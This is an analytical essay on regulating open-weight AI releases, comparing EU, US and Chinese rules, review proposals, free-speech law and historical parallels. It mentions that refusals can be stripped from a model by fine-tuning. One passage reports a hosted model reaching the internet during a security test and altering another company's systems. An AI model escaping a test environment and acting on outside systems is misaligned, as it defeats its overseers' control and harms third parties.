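The exemption also does not cover models that present "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model against theft, although this serves little purpose once anyone can download the weights.

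A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. The French company Mistral, which publishes many open-weight models, reportedly committed to it early. By the time a model goes on the market, developers that sign the code give a safety report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, the code puts more weight on earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to businesses that use the model, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Developers are also supposed to consider how they will release a model when they judge whether its safeguards can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. This test is demanding for open-weight models if developers take it seriously.

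But the developer assesses its own model, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. If the report arrives on launch day, other people may already have the files by the time officials read it. With a hosted model, officials could read the report a month later and still ask for changes that affect every user. The Commission can order a recall, but that comes too late for the copies people have already downloaded.

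### Why Beijing has let the weights out

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services offered to the Chinese public. A company generally has to assess a chatbot's security and register it with the authorities before launching it. The rules cover both open and closed models, but the Centre for Future Generations finds that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. They also suit public chatbots much better than model files that anyone can download.

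China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance for open models. According to Tse and colleagues, it advises developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. Developers who follow this guidance on responsible publishing still decide for themselves whether to publish.

China's written rules matter less than they would elsewhere, because the government has other ways to stop a company. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is sure that Beijing could prevent a release by legal or other means. It follows that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

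In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster disagrees. The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed, and Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese policy emphasizes development and security equally, and Webster thinks officials haven't yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

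Development has taken priority so far because, according to Webster, open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and brought attention, investors and staff to young companies. They undercut the prices of American rivals. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because once a developer publishes its weights, others can supply much of the computing power for users.

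Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would reverse the policy. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online has to get past identity checks and surveillance, with or without a good model, and the hardware to run the largest models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to do so. When Webster wrote in August, American and British testers had recently rated the top Chinese models significantly behind at hacking.

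That reassurance has weakened since November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking than Kimi K3. Either Beijing's limit is above K3.1 Pro's level, or officials did not look closely at the model before its release. Reports in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology suggest the question is still open.

### Four proposals for stricter review

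In July 2026, during the dispute over Chinese models, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei opposed a ban on open weights and proposed that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, pass mandatory safety tests before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

Amodei accepts that open models may be riskier, partly because published weights "cannot be withdrawn", but does not ask that they meet a stricter standard. He says that whether a particular open model is more dangerous "should emerge from testing". An advantage of this approach is that it judges each model on evidence and does not penalize a harmless model for being open.

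Testing can't settle everything Amodei wants it to, however. The statement gives the example of a model that helps someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. A test before release can measure how much the model helps the attacker but not how fast governments would produce vaccines, so somebody has to make assumptions about defence before deciding what score is too high.

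Fair tests would also have to differ in practice, because filters and refusals protect a hosted model much more than a downloaded one. If testers examined each model in the form an attacker could use, open models would face the harder test without any special rule. The July statement does not address this.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees. Lotz adds that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Outside evaluators could be especially useful for an open-weight release, because they could see the results of the developer's own attacks on the model before the weights were released.

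Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that Anthropic would benefit commercially from closer scrutiny of its open competitors. That is a reason to check who would run the tests and set the threshold, but it doesn't show that the tests are a bad idea.

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations proposed letting developers release a model more openly in steps, as the evidence that it is safe becomes more convincing. Bodies such as AI safety institutes would set the standards, and governments would enforce them. The centre says developers should publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that the risks "can be effectively mitigated". It adds that a lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

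This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because a developer can't reverse a release. But it could come close to banning the release of the most capable models. No safeguard inside the weights reliably survives tampering, so a developer would have to show that the model's underlying abilities are harmless or that society can cope with them. A hospital that wants to run a very capable model on its own machines might wait a long time for that evidence.

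In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues try to specify how much stricter the test should be. They sort planned releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages or restrict access. If a model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of ability to help with a biological attack, the developer should suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

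The framework sets each of these limits at a lower level of ability for a model whose weights will be public, because the developer of a hosted model keeps control of access. The developer of an open-weight model should measure what a well-funded attacker could get it to do through fine-tuning.

The framework weighs these dangers against society's ability to withstand them, so a model that is too dangerous this year might be acceptable after banks and hospitals have improved their defences. This is a sensible answer to the worry that a pause will last forever. But a published model becomes available everywhere at once, so Z.AI can't release weights only to countries with good cyber defences.

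Another weakness is that the yellow zone's main tools, such as vetted access, stop working once the weights are released, a limit acknowledged in the framework. They reduce the risk from eventual publication only if the developer is willing to stay at that stage when the results are bad. Since the framework is a guide for developers, nobody outside the company would make it stay there.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, has the opposite concern, that American companies publish too little. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, notes that the leading American companies are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate against threats such as model theft without being sued for acting as a cartel. The paper proposes that, in return, companies using the safe harbour would have to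 publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The bargain addresses a drawback of keeping weights private. American developers release open-weight models irregularly, so a business that builds on one can't count on a successor. If releases followed a schedule, the business could plan for them, and hosting firms would compete to offer each new model cheaply.

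A release schedule also creates pressure to approve the model. The company would want to keep its legal protection, and its customers would be waiting for weights that Congress had promised them. The independent evaluators would need the authority to delay the release, and ideally would have no financial interest in meeting the deadline. But if companies could meet their side of the bargain by releasing models somewhat behind their best, the added risk might be small, because similar weights would often be available already.

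### One model under eight sets of rules

Suppose an American company has trained a model that is as good at hacking as the best hosted models. Training took more than 10^25 operations. The model refuses to attack real systems, but the company's staff removed the refusals in an afternoon. The company wants to post the weights next month under a permissive licence.

| Rules | What the company has to do | What probably happens to the weights |
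|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | Whatever it has promised itself | It publishes if its managers are satisfied |
| US framework, August 2026 | Nothing, if the reported exemption applies | It publishes next month |
| EU AI Act and code | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report | It can publish without approval, and the Commission may object later |
| China's rules, if the company were Chinese | Assess and register any public chatbot | It publishes unless officials step in |
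| Anthropic's proposal | Pass mandatory tests | It depends on whether testers remove the refusals first |
| Centre for Future Generations' tiers | Show that the risks can be mitigated | It keeps them private for now, and perhaps gives researchers access |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Test for the worst case and apply lower limits | It restricts access, or suspends the release if the model crosses a red line |
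| Manhattan Institute's bargain | Pass an independent evaluation, if it wants the safe harbour | It publishes on schedule if the model passes |

If a second company planned to host an identical model, it would be expected under the American framework to give the government up to 30 days with the model, while the first company would not. Tse and colleagues would treat the open model more strictly, and might suspend it while allowing the hosted one. Under Anthropic's proposal, both companies would go to the same testers.

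Only Tse and colleagues explicitly lower the limits because publication is permanent. The Centre for Future Generations achieves a similar result by asking for proof first. The EU's code has a weaker effect of the same kind because it requires safeguards to suit the method of release. Amodei mentions the problem but doesn't build it into the test. The Manhattan Institute would require a check before publication, when it is most useful, but how far the check allowed for permanence would depend on the evaluators. The American framework is the only one that reportedly makes review lighter for weights that nobody can withdraw.

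The result also depends on where the company is based. If the same model came from Moonshot, the American framework would not apply even if it did not exempt open weights, because it covers only American developers. The EU's rules would apply if Moonshot offered the model in Europe, but they would be harder to enforce. Anthropic concedes in its statement that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective and would need Beijing's agreement. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible, at least on biological weapons, since China would also suffer from an epidemic started with the help of a Chinese model.

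## Whether release decisions should be subject to public review

Most developers decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. The case for giving a publicly answerable body some part in that decision rests on three premises:

- Publishing weights affects people who have no say in the decision.
- Nobody can undo it.
- Public bodies have little control over the copies afterwards.

Supporters of review conclude that public control has to come before publication.

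### Testing the premises

Publishing a model's weights affects people who have no say in the decision, and so does withholding them. When an attacker breached South Korean banks this autumn with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, the banks' customers had played no part in DeepSeek's decision to publish the model. Provos's *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports that after the July breach at Hugging Face, commercial AI services blocked the company's attempt to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. A copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines completed the analysis in hours. If nobody had published such a model, Hugging Face would have been worse off because of decisions made elsewhere. The effect on outsiders is therefore a reason to give the public a voice in both kinds of decision, although almost everyone who proposes review wants it only for releases.

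Nobody can retrieve published weights, so the second premise is true in the sense the argument needs.

The third premise is only partly true. Governments can still limit the use of very large models through the firms that host them, but they can do little about a small model or a single determined group.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, is more optimistic about controlling weights after release. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, points out that governments ban guns even though some criminals still get them, and expects a ban on dangerous weights to drive them underground, where ordinary users would not bother to look. That is plausible for ordinary users, but a smuggled model, unlike a smuggled gun, can be copied for everyone who wants it. The comparison also weakens MacCarthy's main argument, because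 review before publication is less necessary if bans work well afterward.

Even if releasing an open-weight model affects people who were not consulted, can't be undone and leaves the developer no control over how the model is used, it doesn't follow that releases should be subject to public review. The same is true of publishing a mathematical proof, a news story or a novel, and few people want officials to approve novels. The argument also needs the premise that the possible harm is serious enough, and a review likely enough to detect it, to justify reviewing. With that premise added, the argument covers only a small number of very capable models, which excludes a model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves.

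The argument is also for *public* control, which requires more than control by officials. Under the American framework of August 2026, the government tests hosted models against criteria it has not published, so citizens can't tell whether the testers did their job.

### What the industry letter defends

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter opposing restrictions that the Trump administration was considering. It started with 25 signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Fortune (2026), and had more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it, while others credit Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after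 people noticed their absence. Other signers include Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and several firms that sell access to open-weight models. DoorDash also signed, while two House committees were investigating its use of Chinese models.

The letter argues that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. It says they also create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On security, it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

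Many of the signers would profit from open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. This financial interest is a reason to check the signers' claims, though several of them are sound.

The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it argues against prohibition. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

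The rule's effect depends on what counts as a demonstrated harm. If somebody must already have been hurt, the rule suits a hosted model, which its developer can still change, but suits published weights badly. If a test before release can demonstrate a harm, the signers could accept a good deal of public review. In their letter, they praise rigorous evaluation and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and argue against bans, but they do not address a short, compulsory test for a few frontier models.

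Anthropic replied three days later. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but denied that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, arguing that those likely to misuse a model are mostly not legitimate American businesses.

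The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) charges in the title of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He expects open-weight models to become basic infrastructure, as the Linux operating system did for the internet, and argues that American limits would ensure that developers build on foreign models instead. He also rejects the idea that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is theft, and finds the accusation hypocritical from companies that trained on other people's writing.

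The infrastructure argument is strong against a ban on using or publishing open-weight models, but weaker against review of the most capable releases. Linux became infrastructure because it was cheap, adaptable and good enough, and most open-weight models that businesses adopt for the same reasons would fall below any sensible threshold for review. A month-long review would do little harm to Masnick's developers, but a year-long one could well lead them to use Qwen instead.

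### Are weights speech?

A review that can stop publication may conflict with freedom of speech, especially in the United States, where courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints (government orders that prevent speech before it happens).

The leading case on computer code began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition, so Bernstein needed a licence to export its source code, the academic paper that described it, and instructions in plain English. He sued. By the time the case reached the federal appeals court, the Commerce Department ran the licensing scheme. Under its rules, anyone could export source code printed on paper, but they needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk.

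In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2-1 for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also makes a computer do things, but the court said that a small amount of "direct functionality" does not cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have.

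The judges applied three conditions from a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, rather than holding that licensing speech is always unlawful. The restraint must last only for a short, fixed period, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed because officials had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court.

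The decision has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Other courts adopted its reasoning anyway, with mixed results for publishers. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

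Rozenshtein argues that weights are different from source code. A programmer can learn from reading source code, but even an expert would learn almost nothing from reading a model's billions of numbers without running it. People publish weights mainly so that a machine can use them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion by comparing weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They overstate the precedent when they write that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected, since according to Rozenshtein the court expressly declined to decide that point.

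An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it admits that the point is contestable. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases part of its case on the public's right to receive information. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument, reasoning that the government can't ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and that a rule that stopped people from using a model might violate their rights in the same way. But Rozenshtein replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That is a fair answer for someone who chats with Claude, but a doctor who isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company may need the weights.

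Rozenshtein seems correct that a developer has no general right to publish weights. The user's right is a more open question, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on either right.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. The older cases suggest what these protections might be. Congress would define which models need review, the agency would have a short deadline, and a developer could get a quick hearing before a judge. The system would then have a good chance of being upheld if courts later decided that weights are speech, and developers would have a fairer process than Anthropic got in June even if courts decided otherwise.

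Mark and Scher also think such a system could be lawful, under a legal standard that would depend on what its tests targeted. If they targeted what a model says, such as instructions for making a weapon, the government would have to show that its rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A rule based on tests of what the model can do would only have to serve an important interest, and could be less narrowly drawn. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because nearly everything it does begins as text.

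First Amendment protections would make risky releases harder to block, because the film-censorship rule requires the government to prove that a release is dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations wants developers to prove that a release is safe, as drug companies must. Mark and Scher recommend both approaches. They compare approving models to approving drugs, but also list the government's burden of proof among the necessary safeguards. Tests can't show that a model is safe, so if the government has to prove its case, developers will be free to publish most models whose danger is uncertain. A law could split the burden by requiring the developer to hand over the model and its test results, and the government to make its case from them.

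A court has blocked an irreversible publication before. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. A judge may be willing to restrain speech when the danger is extreme, but the order is useless once someone else has published the same information.

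### Who would gain from the rules

Closed developers have an interest in rules that slow their open competitors. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to "lock in its own dominance". A company with thousands of staff can also afford a review more easily than a university laboratory can.

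Exempting less capable models, as Anthropic proposes, deals with most of the second problem. A developer that can pay to train a frontier model can usually pay to have it tested, and the government could pay for those that can't. The threshold for exemption has to rise as models improve, because a fixed threshold that covers three companies in 2026 could cover every university in 2029.

American policy currently leans away from public review. MacCarthy attributes the reported exemption for open weights partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the hosted version more rigorously than the one anyone will be able to download.

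A model is more dangerous without its filters, and users can remove the filters from an open model. A rule that gave open models credit for those filters would therefore favour open developers, though those developers might call it bias if testers gave no credit.

Review could reduce the concentration of power that supporters of open weights fear. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests that power would be less concentrated if a handful of executives did not make every decision about safety and release. It recommends assessing each model separately, with independent oversight, and giving the riskiest ones only to vetted researchers. This oversight works only if the overseers are really independent, because a board full of former employees of closed developers would concentrate power further.

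### Whether officials could do it well

Officials often know less about a model than the people who built it, but AISI and CAISI have shown that governments can acquire the skills to test one. They ran most of their tests of open-weight models after publication, though the same staff could run them earlier if they had the weights.

Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and that an agency would need new powers from Congress before it could begin. Rival open-weight models can appear within weeks of each other, so a six-month review could end after competitors had released comparable models.

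A deadline for the agency's review helps, but the law has to specify what happens if the agency misses it. If the developer may then publish, a dangerous model could be released irreversibly because the agency was overworked. If the developer has to keep waiting, officials can block any model by doing nothing, which is much of what the Ninth Circuit objected to in the encryption rules. The least bad option is probably a short deadline that only a judge can extend.

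Farahany describes an alternative called "adverse event reporting", which regulators already use for drugs. The government would collect reports of actual harm instead of guessing at it in advance. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, favours this approach because policymakers understand the technology poorly. It works well for drugs partly because a regulator can take a harmful drug off the market, but a regulator could not withdraw published weights.

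Officials may also use their power against companies they dislike. The Fable 5 shutdown made this fear more credible, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called it a "new instrument of state power" used with nothing on the public record. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the same standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new frontier releases. If so, officials could choose which companies to punish by enforcing the standard selectively.

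The usual reply is that a proper law would restrain officials who already have this power. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria, including how to distinguish a fault that a developer can patch from one that justifies a restriction, and that Congress then write them into law. This reply is convincing for hosted models but less so for open weights, because American officials now have no comparable power over their publication, and a licensing law would create one. Companies that needed encryption licences in the 1990s told researchers that they had good reason not to criticise the process publicly.

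If officials wrongly block a model, its developer can appeal and publish it later, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that they wrongly approved. This justifies accepting somewhat more wrongful refusals than for hosted models, but it doesn't justify accepting many, because a small company may run out of money before it wins its appeal.

### If foreign developers publish anyway

An American agency that blocked a model no better than the Chinese ones Hedlin lists, such as GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, would hurt the developer and protect almost nobody.

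The agency could deal with this by reviewing only models that are clearly more capable, in some dangerous respect, than anything people can already download. The drawback is that the least careful developer in the world would set the standard for everyone else. That would still be better than stopping an American company from releasing a model no more dangerous than one a Chinese company had released a month earlier.

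It is also uncertain whether Chinese companies will keep publishing open models, because Uren reported that Beijing was weighing export restrictions. MacCarthy argues that Washington could encourage cooperation by making access to the American market depend on passing the same safety review, and that exempting open models gives up this leverage. The condition would influence only developers that earn money in America, and Chinese officials might see it as protectionism whatever its purpose.

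### Encryption, bird flu and modified crops

Governments have dealt with hard-to-reverse releases before, and the results varied.

Exporting strong encryption software from the United States generally required a licence, first from the State Department and later from the Commerce Department. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the matter in 1996. In 2000 the government largely gave up requiring licences and let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

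Supporters of open weights often cite this history, and it does show that a state struggles to contain something many people can make. But a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, whereas training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing power, so blocking one developer achieves more. The harms also differ. Encryption mostly protects its user, and governments feared losing the ability to read messages. A model that is good at hacking can directly harm other people.

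The dispute over bird flu research is a closer parallel. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the American government, recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not order this, but the journals waited. Leading flu researchers also paused their experiments.

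A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full. In March the American board looked at revised versions and reversed its first recommendation, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed, and received, an export licence from the Dutch government. Both papers appeared by the end of June. The review delayed publication by about half a year, during which experts argued over the risks in public. The American government also introduced a policy for examining such research earlier, while it was funding the work.

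An advisory board had this much influence because the scientists needed journals and public grants, and Z.AI can publish a model without either. The board's members could also read the papers and identify the dangerous paragraphs, but nobody can read a set of weights that way or reliably remove the dangerous part. A paper only tells a skilled person what to do, while a model can answer questions, write the code and correct the user's mistakes.

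Governments have had more success blocking genetically modified crops. In the EU, a company has to apply before it releases a modified organism into the environment. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and the Commission and national governments decide. Permission to grow or sell the organism lasts at most ten years, and governments can withdraw it earlier if new evidence appears. The EU has approved very few crops for planting, and since 2015 individual countries have been able to refuse even those. Most of them used that right against an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998. The restrictions have largely held, but many scientists think they have also kept useful and safe crops out of European fields. Supporters of open weights fear that a licensing agency would block useful and safe models in the same way.

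The United States approved many more crops, sometimes with conditions. In 1998 it allowed farmers to grow StarLink maize for animal feed but not for human food, because the maize might cause allergies. Two years later StarLink turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, and years of testing and buying back grain nearly eliminated it from the food supply.

Genetically modified crops, like model weights, can multiply without their maker. But maize takes a season to grow, in a field that inspectors can visit, and laboratories can detect modified maize in a shipment of grain. Regulators and companies could not have withdrawn a published model the way they withdrew StarLink maize. European approvals for modified crops also take years, and most AI models would be obsolete by then.

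Blocking release worked best for crops, which are visible and slow to spread, and worst for encryption, which almost anyone could reproduce. A frontier model is hard to make but easy to copy, so a government can expect to stop a particular developer from publishing one, with the effect lasting until another developer catches up.

### Disclosure, advice and the power to block

People who argue about "review" often mean different powers by it. Requiring disclosure is much easier to justify than a power to block a release.

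| | What happens before publication | Main argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | The developer announces the release and publishes its test results | People can't object to or prepare for a release they don't know about | A determined developer can ignore the reaction |
| **Advisory review** | An outside body tests the model and publishes its opinion, and the developer decides | The developer may be wrong, and can't correct the mistake later | Advice works only on developers that care about it |
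| **Power to block** | The developer may not publish if the government proves serious danger | One copy could cause grave harm that no later measure would prevent | Officials may be slow, mistaken or biased, and courts may object |

Outsiders have no say in a release, which is enough to justify disclosure but not a veto, since many private decisions affect people who can't veto them. Most of the objections to public review are also weak against disclosure, because it requires little of a developer beyond tests it should run anyway and gives officials few ways to punish a company. A duty to publish may raise a free speech question, but American courts have often upheld rules requiring companies to state plain facts about their products.

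California's deadline for disclosure is the day a model becomes available, which is early enough for a hosted model. Publishing weights is irreversible, so the report on an open-weight model should come some weeks before release, while hospitals and banks can still prepare and the developer can still change its mind. It should leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the exact method that made the model useful for building a weapon. The developer can give those details to the testers in confidence.

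Advisory review adds a second opinion, which helps when the most optimistic of several developers would otherwise decide for everyone. Reviewers' mistakes do limited damage, because a developer that is sure they are wrong can publish anyway and explain why. The bird flu board reversed its advice within months, and the reversal did no harm because the journals had waited. A developer with customers, investors and insurers would be uncomfortable publishing a model that a respected body had just called dangerous, but the warning might not deter a developer that wanted to be known for defying such bodies, and might even encourage it.

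A government should be able to block a release only when the model could cause grave harm and would be hard to control afterward. That power makes sense for a model that testers have examined with its refusals removed, that could give a small group the means to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and that is much more capable than anything people can already download. The government should have to persuade a judge within weeks and return with new evidence to extend the order. Very few of the open-weight models published so far would come near that standard. Models with ambiguous test results would be harder to decide. The developer could publish such a model if the government had to prove its case, but would have to keep the weights private, perhaps for years, if the developer had to prove safety. Courts may decide which rule the United States can have, but legislatures elsewhere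 will have to choose.
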